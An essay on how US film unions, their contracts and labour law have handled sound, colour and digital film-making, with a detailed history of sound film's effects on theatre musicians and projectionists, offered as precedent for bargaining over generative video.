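# Sound, colour and digital film-making as precedents for union bargaining over generative video

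## Film unions, their contracts and the technologies compared

Film unions in the United States have bargained over new technologies since the late 1920s, when recorded sound began to replace the orchestras that played in cinemas. Colour film, digital editing and digital visual effects later changed film work again. Since 2023 the unions have negotiated over artificial intelligence, which now includes generative video, software that produces moving images, often with sound, from text, pictures or other footage. How well the earlier technologies can predict the results of this bargaining depends partly on how film unions, their contracts and US labour law work.

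### Who represents whom

Film workers mostly move from one production to the next, so the union contract provides much of what a permanent employer would provide elsewhere, including health insurance and a pension. Each group of workers has its own union.

| Union | Whom it represents |
|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America (WGA), with an East and a West branch | Film and television writers |
| Directors Guild of America (DGA) | Directors, assistant directors and unit production managers |
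| SAG-AFTRA | Film, television and radio performers |
| International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) | Most film crew, including sound technicians and editors, and cinema projectionists |
| American Federation of Musicians (AFM) | Theatre, studio and recording musicians in the US and Canada |
| Teamsters Local 399 and the other "Basic Crafts" locals | Drivers, electricians, labourers, plasterers and plumbers |

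The unions differ greatly in size and structure. SAG-AFTRA puts its membership at about 160,000, while the WGA has roughly 11,500 film and television writers, according to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024). IATSE is a federation of local unions, most of them built around a craft. A union's jurisdiction is its agreed right to have its members do a given kind of work, and a new machine often raises the question of whose jurisdiction it falls under.

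In a joint statement published by the DGA (2023), the other unions described their members as working "side-by-side for the same handful of employers". Those employers bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). The film producers' association merged with its television counterpart in 1964, according to the Los Angeles news outlet LAist, and the present AMPTP dates from 1982, when several associations that had negotiated separately combined. According to AMPTP's *Members, History, and Mission*, it now bargains for 300 production entities, including Amazon, Apple, Disney and Netflix. AMPTP's *Welcome to the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* reports that it negotiates nearly sixty industry-wide agreements.

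The major studios sign the same terms, so none of them can undercut the others by refusing a clause on a new technology. This also means a union has to get all of them to agree at once. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, which matters a good deal for visual effects.

*Labor Troubles*, a history of film work in the early sound years, shows that when sound arrived, IATSE already represented projectionists and photographers, and the AFM represented musicians. Five unions had signed the first Studio Basic Agreement with nine producers in November 1926. Film actors, however, had no effective union. Actors' Equity, the stage actors' union, had tried for years to organise them and failed, and the Screen Actors Guild, one of the two unions that later merged into SAG-AFTRA, dates from 1933. The record on sound is therefore mostly about musicians and projectionists, and it offers much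 less evidence of how an actors' union bargains over a new technology.

### How a contract is made and enforced

A film union contract sets minimums, and individuals with enough standing can negotiate for more. According to Brookings, the 2023 WGA contract guaranteed the lowest-paid writer on a television staff at least $4,362 a week and set the top minimum for an original screenplay at just over $160,000. The contracts also provide for residuals, which are further payments to a worker when a finished film or programme is reused.

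Each contract runs for a fixed term, usually three years, and then comes up for renewal, in what is called the contract cycle. In 2026 the studios pressed the writers for a five-year contract and settled for four, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*. SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract also runs for four years. The studios proposed the extra year for stability, and the union says it agreed only once they had made it worthwhile, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The union's television animation contracts followed in October, also with four-year terms, as Ray (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*.

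Film unions start preparing for a new contract long before the old one expires. SAG-AFTRA began collecting members' demands at "wages and working conditions" meetings in 2025. A committee turned these into proposals, negotiated a deal with the AMPTP and sent it to a vote that closed on June 4, 2026. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reported that more than 90% of those who voted approved the deal, on a turnout of about 19%. IATSE also holds separate talks for each craft. In 2024 each of its 13 West Coast studio locals spent part of a six-week period negotiating its own craft's issues before the general talks resumed, according to IATSE's *Hollywood Basic Bargaining Update* (2024). A technology that threatens one craft can therefore come up in that craft's own talks, where the local knows the work but lacks the bargaining power of the whole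 union.

Old contract terms carry over unless the parties change them. According to the WGA's summary of its 2026 agreement, everything in the 2023 contract stands except where the new negotiations amended it. A clause on technology therefore tends to stay until somebody bargains it away, and the contract in force at any time contains terms from many earlier rounds of bargaining.

A strike is the union's main weapon when talks fail. It halts productions, and both sides lose money until one of them compromises. US union contracts commonly forbid strikes while they are in force, so the threat is strongest around the expiry date. Disputes during the term usually go to arbitration. The union files a claim that an employer has broken the contract, and if the two sides cannot settle it, a neutral arbitrator decides. The 2026 WGA agreement, for instance, added five arbitrators to the Los Angeles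 panel and provided for five in New York. Arbitrators ordinarily interpret existing terms rather than write new ones, so arbitration may offer workers very little if a machine arrives in the second year of a four-year contract that has no clause covering it.

### Bargaining over the decision and over its effects

Federal law gives unions a second route to bargaining between contract expiry dates. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Congress passed it several years after sound films had eliminated most cinema orchestras, so the musicians of the 1920s had no such law to rely on.

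When an employer wants to introduce a new machine, it may have to bargain with the union over the decision itself or only over the effects. *Decision bargaining* concerns whether to adopt the machine. Where the duty applies, the employer must wait until the two sides agree or reach an impasse, meaning a genuine deadlock. *Effects bargaining* takes the decision as made and covers what happens to the workers, such as severance pay, transfers to other jobs and the order of layoffs. A union with a right to decision bargaining can delay the machine and demand concessions in return for agreeing to it. That agreement is the most valuable thing the union can withhold, and it loses this leverage if it can bargain only over effects.

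The employer must meet the union, supply relevant information and consider proposals honestly, but it does not have to agree to anything, and neither right gives the union a veto.

In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees who did the same work under similar conditions. The company wanted cheaper labour, and unions and employers are used to settling wages and staffing.

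The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). A cleaning company that was losing money at a Brooklyn nursing home gave up the job and dismissed about 35 workers on three days' notice, refusing to discuss the matter with their newly elected union. Seven of the nine justices held that the company had no duty to bargain over the decision. They set a balancing test for management decisions that cost jobs but concern something other than the employment relationship, under which an employer must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The company did have to bargain over the effects of its decision, "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time".

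A new machine may do the same work more cheaply, as the contractor did in *Fibreboard*, or it may change what the company makes. In a footnote to *First National Maintenance*, the Supreme Court listed automation among the decisions on which it expressed no view.

The closest case from the film business concerns projectionists. In the 1990s the Regal cinema chain dismissed IATSE projectionists in Richmond, Akron and Fort Wayne and gave their tasks to theatre managers, arguing that automation had left hardly any job to preserve. Machines had taken over much of the work. A platter system, which holds a whole film spliced into one continuous strip, had ended reel changes during shows, and computers ran the curtains and lights. But in *Regal Cinemas, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2003), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order to reinstate the projectionists. Those advances had all come before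 1995, the remaining tasks still needed doing, and Regal had moved them to managers to save on wages. The judges wrote that Regal had acted "not because of technological change". On that reasoning, an employer that cut the jobs when it installed the machines would have had a better argument, so the case helps film unions less than its result suggests.

The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*'s move to an all-digital format is an example that favours employers. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, acknowledged that the move was a "core entrepreneurial decision" and so outside the duty to bargain, as the court's opinion in *PG Publishing Co Inc v. NLRB* (2023) records. A studio would look like Regal if it used generative video to produce the same shots with fewer people, and more like the newspaper if it built a new kind of product around the technology. Most studios will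 probably have both motives, and the leading cases give no clear rule for that.

Contract language can override all of this. The Regal contracts gave the company the right to introduce new equipment "and to automate", and obliged it to negotiate the effects on employees. The locals had apparently given up the right to bargain over the decision to introduce machines. They won because the court read the clause as covering only new technology and methods, whereas the company had moved unchanged work to managers.

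The NLRB's view of how broadly to read such clauses has shifted with its membership. Under a 2019 ruling, an employer could act alone if its action fell within the "compass or scope" of the contract's wording. The NLRB ended this rule in a case about cameras in trucks, where a clause let the employer "implement changes in equipment". It went back to an older standard, under which a union gives up its right to bargain only by a clear and unmistakable waiver. The labour-law blog OnLabor (2024) reported the change that December. The change may not last, because the Senate has since confirmed a third Republican member and the new majority is likely to reconsider precedents of this kind, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*.

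Film unions therefore have good reason to get their rights over new machines written into the contract. The parties may bargain voluntarily over a decision that the law leaves to management, and the resulting clause is enforceable, but a union cannot insist on such a subject to the point of deadlock. In 1981 the Supreme Court observed that clauses giving unions a part in decisions about the scope of a business were rare across American industry, and that clauses on notice of such decisions and their effects were more common.

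### The five technologies

The dates below mark the first important commercial uses. General adoption came later, sometimes by many years.

- **Sound (1926–27).** Warner Bros. released *Don Juan* with a recorded score in 1926 and *The Jazz Singer*, with some spoken dialogue, in 1927. The equipment played recorded sound through loudspeakers in step with the picture.
- **Colour (1932–1950).** Technicolor's three-strip camera recorded the full range of colour on three separate negatives from 1932, and Kodak's colour negative of 1950 did so on a single strip that ordinary cameras could use.
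- **Digital editing (1989).** Avid's Media Composer and systems like it let an editor rearrange shots on a computer without cutting film.
- **Digital visual effects (early 1990s).** Computers generated creatures, objects and settings realistic enough to sit beside filmed footage, as in *Jurassic Park* (1993).
- **Generative video (2023).** Tools such as Runway's Gen-2 began to produce short moving images from a written description.

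These machines threatened different things. Sound replaced a live performance with a recording of one, while an editing system kept the editor but changed the tools. Any comparison with generative video has to start with which of these changes it resembles, and the answer may differ from craft to craft.

### What a prediction would have to name

A useful prediction has to specify the terms, the timing and the outcomes, and it can be right about one and wrong about the others. Predicting only that the unions will win some protections is uninformative, because that is almost certain to happen.

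A forecast of contract terms should specify what kind of clause will appear (such as a minimum crew size, a right to notice or a payment into a common fund), which workers it will cover and what exceptions it will have. A forecast of timing needs a starting point as well as an end, since a delay measured from a machine's first public showing may be years longer than one measured from its general use. The contract cycle also narrows the range of likely dates. The WGA's current agreement runs to May 1, 2030, so a major new term for writers is more likely around that date than in 2028, unless the parties reopen the contract early.

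Outcomes are what happens to jobs, hours and pay, and they can differ from what the contract terms suggest. A clause that requires two projectionists in every booth does not help projectionists if the booths close. Employment can also stay steady under a weak contract because audiences want more films.

We can have only modest confidence in any of these predictions, because there are just four earlier technologies to learn from. A pattern with a 50% chance of holding for each technology would hold for all four one time in sixteen. Someone who searches the record will test many more than sixteen patterns, so we should expect a few to fit all four by chance alone.

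The four cases are also not independent. They come from one industry, with many of the same unions and employers, and later negotiators knew what earlier ones had signed. Counting each union's contract separately would lengthen the list without adding much information. Outside events also affected the results. The Depression began two years after *The Jazz Singer*, which makes it impossible to know how many musicians' jobs sound alone would have eliminated. The description of the early cases is also somewhat one-sided. *Labor Troubles* draws much of its detail from *Film Daily*, whose readers, it warns, were the cinema owners the unions were fighting.

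The history of sound, colour and digital film-making can show how a staffing rule loses its value, or why unions win a clause after the jobs have gone. Readers can then check whether the same conditions hold for generative video. This history cannot support a claim about how often film unions obtain a given term, such as in three cases out of four.

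## Who lost and who gained work when sound arrived

Between 1928 and 1931, about half of the union musicians who played in American theatres lost those jobs, while the theatres' projectionists got better pay. Most of the evidence comes from two studies that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 1931. The August study was a national overview based on interviews with employers and union leaders and on the unions' own records. The November study was a detailed count in Washington, D.C.

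### Theatre musicians

The national figures come from the AFM's defence fund. Working members had to pay 2% of their income into it, so the treasurer's accounts showed how many theatre musicians had earnings in a given year. That number fell from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 13,860 the next year and 9,795 in 1930–31. The bureau printed the two-year loss as 9,885, but its figures give 9,985, slightly more than half. In New York City, the number of musicians working in theatres fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931, a loss of 53%.

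These figures probably understate the losses. They leave out non-union players, and *Labor Troubles* reports that most small-town musicians were not in the union. The count also starts after some theatres had already dismissed their orchestras. About 22,000 union members worked in cinema pits in 1926, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in the New York musicians' union magazine *Allegro* that paraphrases the historian Robin D. G. Kelley. Measured from that year, the loss by 1931 would be about 55%.

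Some estimates from the time were much too high. TIME's *Music* (May 1929) reported an estimate that sound films had put 35,000 musicians out of work, far more than the union had ever had in cinema pits. Joseph Weber, the AFM's president, later told TIME that 10,000 were jobless, which fits the levy figures much better.

The musicians who lost work were mainly those in theatres that showed only films, as most American cinemas did. In August the bureau reported that the largest "de luxe" theatres, with orchestras of 50 to 75, had kept their musicians, as had theatres that mixed films with vaudeville. Those orchestras also accompanied live acts. The film-only theatres had employed between one and seven musicians each, and those musicians lost their jobs when sound came in. Variety (1928) had already reported that the Loew's chain removed orchestras and organists from 20 theatres in the New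 York area but kept musicians in its main vaudeville houses.

The bureau chose Washington for its second study because it believed the Depression had hurt the city less than any other of its size. Every cinema there had installed sound. The bureau compared the number of musicians before and after the local union and the theatre owners signed an agreement in October 1930. Washington's cinemas were segregated, and the bureau counted the two groups separately.

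| Washington theatres | Musicians before | Musicians after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 de luxe theatres with vaudeville (white patrons) | 78 | 61 |
| 5 large downtown cinemas (white patrons) | 58 | 8 |
| 5 small downtown cinemas (white patrons) | 6 | 0 |
| 11 large neighbourhood cinemas (white patrons) | 22 | 1 |
| 12 small neighbourhood cinemas (white patrons) | 14 | 0 |
| 12 cinemas for Black patrons | 23 | 2 |

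Theatres for white patrons lost slightly over 60% of their musicians, and theatres for Black patrons lost 91%. The difference comes from the three de luxe theatres, all of which served white patrons. In the other theatres for white patrons, the number of musicians fell from 100 to 9, which is also a 91% loss. The table also corrects the August study on one point by showing that even the de luxe theatres cut 17 positions.

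The bureau then tried to find out what had happened to 101 of the dismissed white musicians. Only 11 had full-time work in music, mostly in restaurants and hotels. Another 19 had part-time musical work, 21 had moved to other occupations, 20 had left the city and 22 had found no job. The bureau could not trace the other eight. The 11 full-time jobs may not have been a net gain for musicians, because some hotel and restaurant orchestras had dismissed their own players to hire people from the theatres.

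The bureau's agent visited about 50 of these musicians at home. One widow who had earned $42.50 a week as an organist took a department store job at $16. Another organist became chief usher for $10 a week, plus $15 for handling the theatre's advertising. A few did well, including a man who had been studying law while he played and started work as a lawyer a week after he was dismissed. But most of those the agent met disliked their new circumstances and wanted to return to music.

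Radio created some new work for musicians. One Washington station paid local players $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931, up from $8,133 in all of 1930. But Weber estimated that only 500 to 600 musicians nationwide earned a living from broadcasting.

Film studios hired even fewer musicians. Weber put the whole film music workforce in 1930 at about 250 Hollywood players, according to *Labor Troubles*. The union's advertisements put it at 300, according to Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music*. That is roughly one recording job for every 33 to 40 theatre musicians displaced. A newspaper reported in 1929 that the musicians who got those jobs were earning "concert artists' wages", and the AFM capped their work at nine hours a week.

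Some observers expected studio work to make up for the losses. In April 1929 the *New York Times* argued that the new sound studios, with two or more orchestras each, meant good business for musicians. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, says the newspaper was optimistic because it did not know how many musicians were out of work and how few the studios could employ.

### Projectionists

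Projectionists gained from sound, though the two studies disagree about how many jobs it created. A silent film usually needed one licensed operator and a boy to help him. The bureau reported in the August study that most theatres with union agreements now used two licensed operators, which had "theoretically doubled" the chances of employment. IATSE's membership rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed the whole increase to projectionists. Representatives of the five large theatre chains went further, claiming that sound had added more operators than the 10,000 or so musicians it had displaced.

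The chains' claim is hard to reconcile with the union's own figures, which show that IATSE grew by about 7,700 members in total. The claim could be right only if a few thousand of the new operators were outside the union.

In Washington the bureau found almost no new projection jobs. The 36 theatres for white patrons in its count had employed 69 licensed operators and 34 assistants, 103 people in all. After sound arrived, they employed 107 licensed operators and no assistants. Licensed jobs therefore rose by 55%, while the number of people in the booths rose by 4%. This may explain much of the disagreement, since an assistant who became a full operator would have added to the union's membership without adding a worker to the theatre. If other cities resembled Washington, theatres that adopted sound mostly promoted people who already worked in the booth.

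Assistants who were promoted had earned about $15 a week and now earned between $40 and $85. Pay for licensed operators rose from $65 to $80 in the de luxe theatres, but by less than $3 in the smallest neighbourhood cinemas. The Washington local reported no permanently unemployed members, and 38 of the projectionists held another regular job.

The gains were partly temporary. With early sound equipment, somebody had to keep the discs in step with the picture and adjust the volume, which gave the unions a case for larger crews. That case weakened as the machines improved. *Labor Troubles* reports that New York's projectionists accepted a 25% pay cut over two years after their contracts began to expire in August 1930.

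Very few displaced musicians could have moved into these jobs. The two unions had agreed to help each other in strikes, but they had no arrangement for moving musicians into projection work. In Washington, the projectionists' own assistants moved up. An industry-wide total that set projectionists' gains against musicians' losses would therefore be a poor measure of what happened to the musicians.

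### Actors, extras and stage performers

Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, studied actors' film careers before, during and after the arrival of sound. The transition brought a substantial increase in the number of careers that ended, among minor actors as well as stars, but the total number of actors in films also rose substantially.

Another version of Hanssen's paper covers nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940. It measures the hazard rate, the chance that a career still under way will end in a given period. The rate in the silent era was between 50 and 70 percent of the rate during the transition, and in the sound era it was about 90 percent. Film acting was therefore still a riskier occupation after the transition than in the silent era, even though there was more of it. The data cannot show why any particular career ended, and some would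 have ended anyway.

Poor voices were only one reason silent film stars lost work. *The Birth of the Talkies* describes John Gilbert, whose slight voice disappointed audiences who knew him as a great screen lover. Clara Bow and Mary Pickford had adequate voices and made successful first talkies, but their screen images suited sound films less well, and both retired in the early 1930s. Joan Crawford and Gary Cooper became more popular. Many new openings went to stage actors. Actors' Equity put the number of newcomers to talking pictures at 2,800, most of them already its members.

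Extras lost work because sound equipment changed the kinds of films studios wanted to make, not because a machine did their job. Studios making talkies preferred small casts and shot fewer crowd scenes. Central Casting, the agency through which the producers hired extras, reported that extras as a group earned $333,000 less in 1928 than in 1927. By 1930 it had 17,541 people registered and work for about 800 a day, at an average of $9.13, according to *Labor Troubles*.

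Sound hurt live acts in cinemas more directly, because a short sound film could replace them in the programme. In 1929 the heads of Equity and IATSE announced that talkies had caused no unemployment problem for actors or stagehands. Two years later the bureau reported that vaudeville performers and stagehands were joining the musicians among the unemployed. Sound was not the only cause, since the number of theatres available to touring plays had already fallen from 1,500 in 1917 to fewer than 500 in 1927, when nearly all films were still silent.

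### The theatre owner's sum

According to Allegro, sound equipment cost a theatre between $9,000 and $15,000, while an orchestra of 15 could cost nearly $50,000 a year. The equipment price is plausible, since *Battle of the Giants*, a history of the sound companies, gives a standard installation charge of $12,000 in February 1927. On these figures, an owner who dismissed the orchestra would recover the purchase price in 9 to 16 weeks.

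This sum leaves out the cost of running the equipment. Harvard Business Reports (1930), a collection of business cases, includes the calculations of a 2,000-seat cinema near Cleveland that considered installing sound in late 1928. Its manager expected to spend about $1,000 more each week, though the itemised costs add up to $920. The largest were $350 for more expensive films, $190 for projectionists' wages, $150 for synchronisation and $100 for sound newsreels. The equipment itself accounted for $80.

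Together, the two sources imply a much slower payback. An orchestra at $50,000 a year cost about $960 a week. Sound added $840 a week in running costs, so the owner saved only $120 a week and would have needed between one and a half and two and a half years to recover the purchase price. A cinema with five musicians at the same average wage would have saved about $320 a week, which might not have covered the extra running costs. These figures are rough because they combine different theatres and a small cinema would have paid less for its films. Still, they suggest that savings on musicians alone cannot explain why most cinemas bought sound.

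The Cleveland manager's reason was that rival theatres with sound "were drawing an abnormal attendance". His list of costs and benefits included no saving on musicians. His cinema sold about 14,000 tickets a week at 40 cents each, and needed to sell roughly 2,300 more, a rise of 16%, to cover the added expense. *The Birth of the Talkies* records that in July 1929 the general manager of the Fox studio said cinemas were doing 30% more business than the year before.

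Wage cuts would probably not have saved the orchestras. Even if the musicians had played for free, cinema owners would still have wanted sound films, which left an orchestra little to do.

Sound also weakened the position of musicians who still had work. In July 1929 the 20 players at a San Francisco theatre each asked for $45 more a week after management added a third daily show. The theatre combined films with vaudeville, and sound had largely spared musicians at such theatres. The company considered dropping the vaudeville and dismissing the entire orchestra, which it could do on two weeks' notice. According to Harvard Business Reports, executives who wanted to refuse the demand argued that sound pictures had already reduced musicians' bargaining power.

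### How much of the loss was due to the Depression

The timing of the losses suggests that sound caused most of them, even though the stock market crashed in October 1929, midway through the period the levy figures cover. About 59% of the two-year loss had occurred by 1929–30, when cinema audiences were still growing. *Allegro* puts weekly attendance at 50 million in 1926 and 90 million in 1930. *Surviving the Great Depression*, a history of the film business in those years, implies about 80 million for 1930, 70 million for 1931 and 55 million for 1932. On either account, the audience shrank only after most of the musicians had gone. Loew's had also dismissed its orchestras a year before the crash.

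The cause of the 4,065 job losses in the second year is harder to identify. Theatre owners short of money cut vaudeville first, and with it the orchestras that had survived sound because they accompanied live acts. Those musicians lost their jobs to both the Depression and sound, since a full programme of sound films was cheaper than one with live acts.

Washington largely escaped the Depression, so if the Depression had been the main cause of musicians' job losses, the city should have lost a smaller share of its musicians than the country as a whole. It lost a larger share, and by then all of its cinemas had sound, compared with only about 60% of American theatres. The comparison is imperfect because Washington's agreement came a year after the crash, and its theatre owners may have been worried about the economy too.

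The Depression probably hurt musicians more by making it harder to find new work than by eliminating their existing jobs. In a stronger economy, more of them might have found work in hotels and restaurants or teaching private pupils. Even in Washington, fewer than half of the union's 443 professional members had permanent or temporary jobs as musicians in 1931.

### Britain and Japan

British musicians, who had a different union and different contracts, lost their cinema work in much the same way. Izod's *Screen Tests* uses the records of the Musicians' Union's Glasgow branch. In September 1929, when 14 Scottish cinemas had sound, the branch counted 70 unemployed musicians in Scotland. A year later, only 27 cinemas still lacked sound, and between 480 and 500 musicians were out of work. By January 1931 the change was almost complete.

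The national evidence for Britain is weaker. In June 1931, employment exchanges listed 4,478 musicians as wholly unemployed. When a member of Parliament asked how many had lost their jobs to talking films, the Minister of Labour replied that she had no information on this (Hansard, 1931). Britain was also in a slump, so the Scottish figures are useful mainly because they show unemployment rising as cinemas installed sound.

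Japanese silent films had a different kind of performer, the *benshi*, a live narrator who explained the story and spoke the characters' lines. Leading benshi were celebrities, and some people chose a cinema for its narrator more than for its film. Two theatres in Tokyo had sound by mid-1929, but Japanese studios went on making silent films well into the 1930s, and the benshi lasted longer than American cinema orchestras. By the end of the decade their occupation had nearly vanished. Japan's economy had begun to recover by 1932, so a prolonged slump is unlikely to explain the decline. The benshi's popularity and the slow pace of Japanese conversion seem to have delayed the loss of their jobs but did not prevent it.

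### Whose work the machine replaced

Sound eliminated the work of cinema musicians and benshi, the live narrators of Japanese silent films, because one recorded performance could replace live performances in every cinema. The few hundred people who made the recordings gained work, as did projectionists, who still had to be in each cinema to run the machine.

Occupation alone did not reliably predict who would lose work. A violinist who accompanied only films would probably lose the job, while an equally skilled one in a vaudeville orchestra could keep it as long as the theatre kept its live acts. Studios still needed actors but wanted different skills from them, and many of the new jobs went to other people.

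The example of extras shows that a technology can also reduce work it does not perform, by changing what producers choose to make. Anyone forecasting the effects of generative video therefore has to consider both which tasks the software can do and which kinds of scenes and films it makes more attractive to produce. They should also allow for the possibility that some members of the same craft, and of the same union, will gain work while others lose it.

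## Staffing minimums and standby pay

Sound films left cinema orchestras with little to do, but some owners kept paying them for months or years because union contracts required it. A staffing minimum is the smallest number of people an employer must hire for a task. Standby pay is paid to workers whom a machine has left with little or nothing to do. A cinema that had to employ seven musicians during a film with a recorded score was mostly giving them standby pay.

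An owner will accept a staffing minimum or standby pay if refusing would cost more. A 2,000-seat cinema near Cleveland that considered sound in 1928 sold about $5,600 worth of tickets a week, and five musicians at the average wage cost about $15,600 a year. If a strike by those five could have closed the cinema for three weeks, the owner would have lost slightly more in ticket sales than by paying them to sit idle for a year. If the cinema could have opened without them, a strike would have cost the owner little and saved their wages.

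Staffing minimums predated sound film. AFM locals set the number of musicians according to the size and type of the theatre, as TIME explained in 1929. The dispute was over whether those numbers would still apply once a cinema had sound equipment.

### St. Louis, 1927 to 1930

The St. Louis local won some of the best-known standby terms. Its members at the Grand Central, a cinema run by the Skouras brothers, received full pay for seven weeks without playing. Allegro credits this to a strike in 1927, while *Labor Troubles* places it a year before the autumn 1927 negotiations.

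The local had already begun to make concessions to smaller cinemas. Variety (1927) reported that in August 1927 the local agreed to let neighbourhood houses with 500 to 850 seats employ only three players, and those with fewer than 500 seats only one. Very few cinemas had sound then, so the concession was probably about what small owners could afford.

That autumn the Grand Central's musicians again asked for pay during sound films. The dispute spread to a cinema in East St. Louis, where other workers refused to cross the picket line. In February 1928 somebody bombed the building. The union called off the strike in March, when the Skouras brothers promised to stop dismissing whole orchestras. The Grand Central kept seven musicians, who played for two or three minutes between films and drew a full week's wage. *Labor Troubles* points out that this cost the company very little compared with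 what it had saved through earlier layoffs.

The terms soon got worse. *Variety* (1928) reported that the Skouras brothers, another owner named Harry Koplar and 25 smaller cinemas settled with the union over sound in September 1928. According to *Labor Troubles*, the musicians' new contract required five players per theatre, cut pay by $13 a week and ran for only one year. When the long dispute ended in December 1929, the union got what the book calls "a few face-saving concessions".

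Another strike followed in 1930. The settlement guaranteed work for 100 musicians over a 30-week season, according to Exhibitors Herald-World's *Hundred Musicians Get Work As St. Louis Strike Is Ended* (1930). Half of those jobs were at the Ambassador and the Fox, which both brought back their stage shows. Two other large cinemas had to employ only two musicians each. The union had wanted the St. Louis, another large cinema, to expand its orchestra from 12 players to 20, but got 13. By then the minimum mostly protected musicians who had live acts to accompany.

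Short contracts made it easier for owners to reduce the number of musicians. Many contracts expired every year on August 31, so an owner who had agreed to five players could ask for fewer the next year. Longer contracts gave more protection. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, found that some ran for several years and kept orchestras employed after the owner wanted to drop them, though in other cases the theatre paid to end the contract early.

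### The strikes of 1928

Other locals tried to follow St. Louis. The AFM already had a model for standby pay from radio. When a Chicago theatre broadcast its orchestra to another theatre, the union required a second orchestra of the same size to sit silent in the receiving theatre. The New York local drafted a contract that would have paid each musician $200 a week during sound films, with no duty to play, when the average theatre musician earned about $60 a week.

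In Seattle, the owner John Danz offered to employ eight musicians and closed a cinema rather than accept a 15-piece orchestra. The best-documented strike was in Chicago, where James Petrillo, later the AFM's national president, led the local. He demanded four musicians in every neighbourhood cinema and six in any that had sound equipment, so installing the equipment would have increased the number of musicians an owner had to hire. He also wanted four weeks' notice of dismissal instead of two. The owners refused, and about 750 musicians walked out of some 200 theatres, according to Variety's *Musicians Open Key Fight on Talkers* (1928). The neighbourhood cinemas stayed open, some with mechanical music and others with none.

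The same article describes a dispute a week earlier that went differently. The Illinois, a Chicago playhouse, had a contract for 13 pit musicians but had booked a play without music. Its manager was willing to pay them to do nothing. Petrillo insisted that they play, and when he called them out on strike, the stagehands left too. The play opened the following night, after the manager agreed to employ the musicians and let them play for the entire run. A playhouse could not put on a play without its stagehands, but a cinema needed only its projectionists, who had not joined the musicians' walkout.

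The 1928 strikes did not stop the layoffs. By August the AFM had renegotiated half of its 300 theatre contracts, most of them at existing pay but with smaller orchestras. Strikes were also less common than some later accounts suggest. *Labor Troubles* and Allegro both list Omaha among the cities that had one, but in September Variety reported that Omaha's theatres had reached agreement "without battle". One theatre there accepted a minimum of 12 musicians and was employing 14.

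Musicians could find it hard to benefit even from a signed contract. At the Strand in Akron, they played for 15 minutes a day but had to stay in the pit for three hours, or six on Sundays. Anyone who left early broke the contract. Variety (1928) reported that the San Francisco union won a six-day week and a pay rise in a two-year agreement with local managers in September 1928. By May 1929 the union was suing cinemas with sound to make them employ its members at all.

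The one way musicians could stop sound films was to refuse to record the music. The St. Louis local wanted the AFM to order this, but the conventions of 1928 and 1929 declined. Weber, the AFM's president, feared that the studios would guarantee annual salaries to players who left the union. The studios needed only a few hundred, so he may well have been right. But the decision left cinema musicians to strike where owners could most easily do without them. By 1931 Weber admitted that musicians could not close a single theatre by refusing to work.

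### Appeals to the audience

The AFM spent its money on persuading the public instead. It bought advertisements in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines, and in 1930 it founded the Music Defense League, which people joined by mailing in a coupon. The advertisements showed a robot grinding up instruments or courting an unwilling muse. Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* quotes Weber's 1931 prediction that audiences "will tire of mechanical music and will want the real thing".

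More than three million people sent in coupons, but the number of theatre musicians still fell, to about 4,100 by 1934. Smithsonian magazine puts the League's spending at over $500,000, while Leiter puts the campaign's cost at nearly $1 million over two years. The higher figure would have paid about 320 musicians for a year at the average wage.

Leiter thinks the League slowed the loss of jobs a little, but he offers no comparison to show it. His evidence of public support includes a newspaper's street interviews, in which five of six people wanted the orchestras back. The support may have been sincere, but signing a coupon was free, and cinema owners were looking at ticket sales, which had risen with sound.

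New York's musicians tried a more direct approach in 1936. About 5,000 people attended a rally at the Manhattan Opera House, where an official of the union local proposed a boycott of neighbourhood cinemas that had no musicians. Members then picketed across the city and asked managers in person to hire orchestras. None of this produced concrete results, and the picket lines shrank over the winter.

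In 1937 the local concentrated on the RKO chain, which had 28 theatres in the city, and 200 members staged a sit-in at the RKO Palace. A week into the campaign, the AFM's convention rejected the local's 14 proposals for restricting mechanical music. The local had also spent heavily on strike pay and relief, and its board ended the campaign on July 8. The musicians had been out of most cinemas for years, so they had no work to withhold and depended entirely on customers staying away.

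### The second projectionist

Projectionists had a much stronger position than musicians, because a cinema could not show a film without a projectionist. In 1928 a Minneapolis theatre agreed to add a second projectionist to each shift, although the union had asked for crews of three. Three large cinemas in St. Louis went from three projectionists to six, while musicians' contracts that summer were shrinking the city's orchestras.

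The New York projectionists' contract of September 1928 based staffing on the type of sound system. It required two men on each shift for any film with sound on disc. For sound on film, it required the second man only if the programme included more than 1,000 feet of sound film, about 11 minutes. Discs needed more attention, so the second operator had real work to do.

That work soon disappeared. Studios largely abandoned discs, and breakdowns became rarer. By April 1931 studios were supplying prints with uniform sound levels, so operators no longer needed instructions for adjusting the volume. As contracts expired from August 1930, many projectionists lost their second operator. Cinema owners saved $18.7 million by laying off projectionists and stagehands or cutting their pay, citing the end of sound on disc as a reason.

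A cinema still needed one projectionist in 1931, so the union could still stop the show. That leverage was enough to keep one person in the booth but often not two. Simpler equipment also made projectionists easier to replace. In Kansas City, a rival association of non-union projectionists was fighting the IATSE local in court by November 1930.

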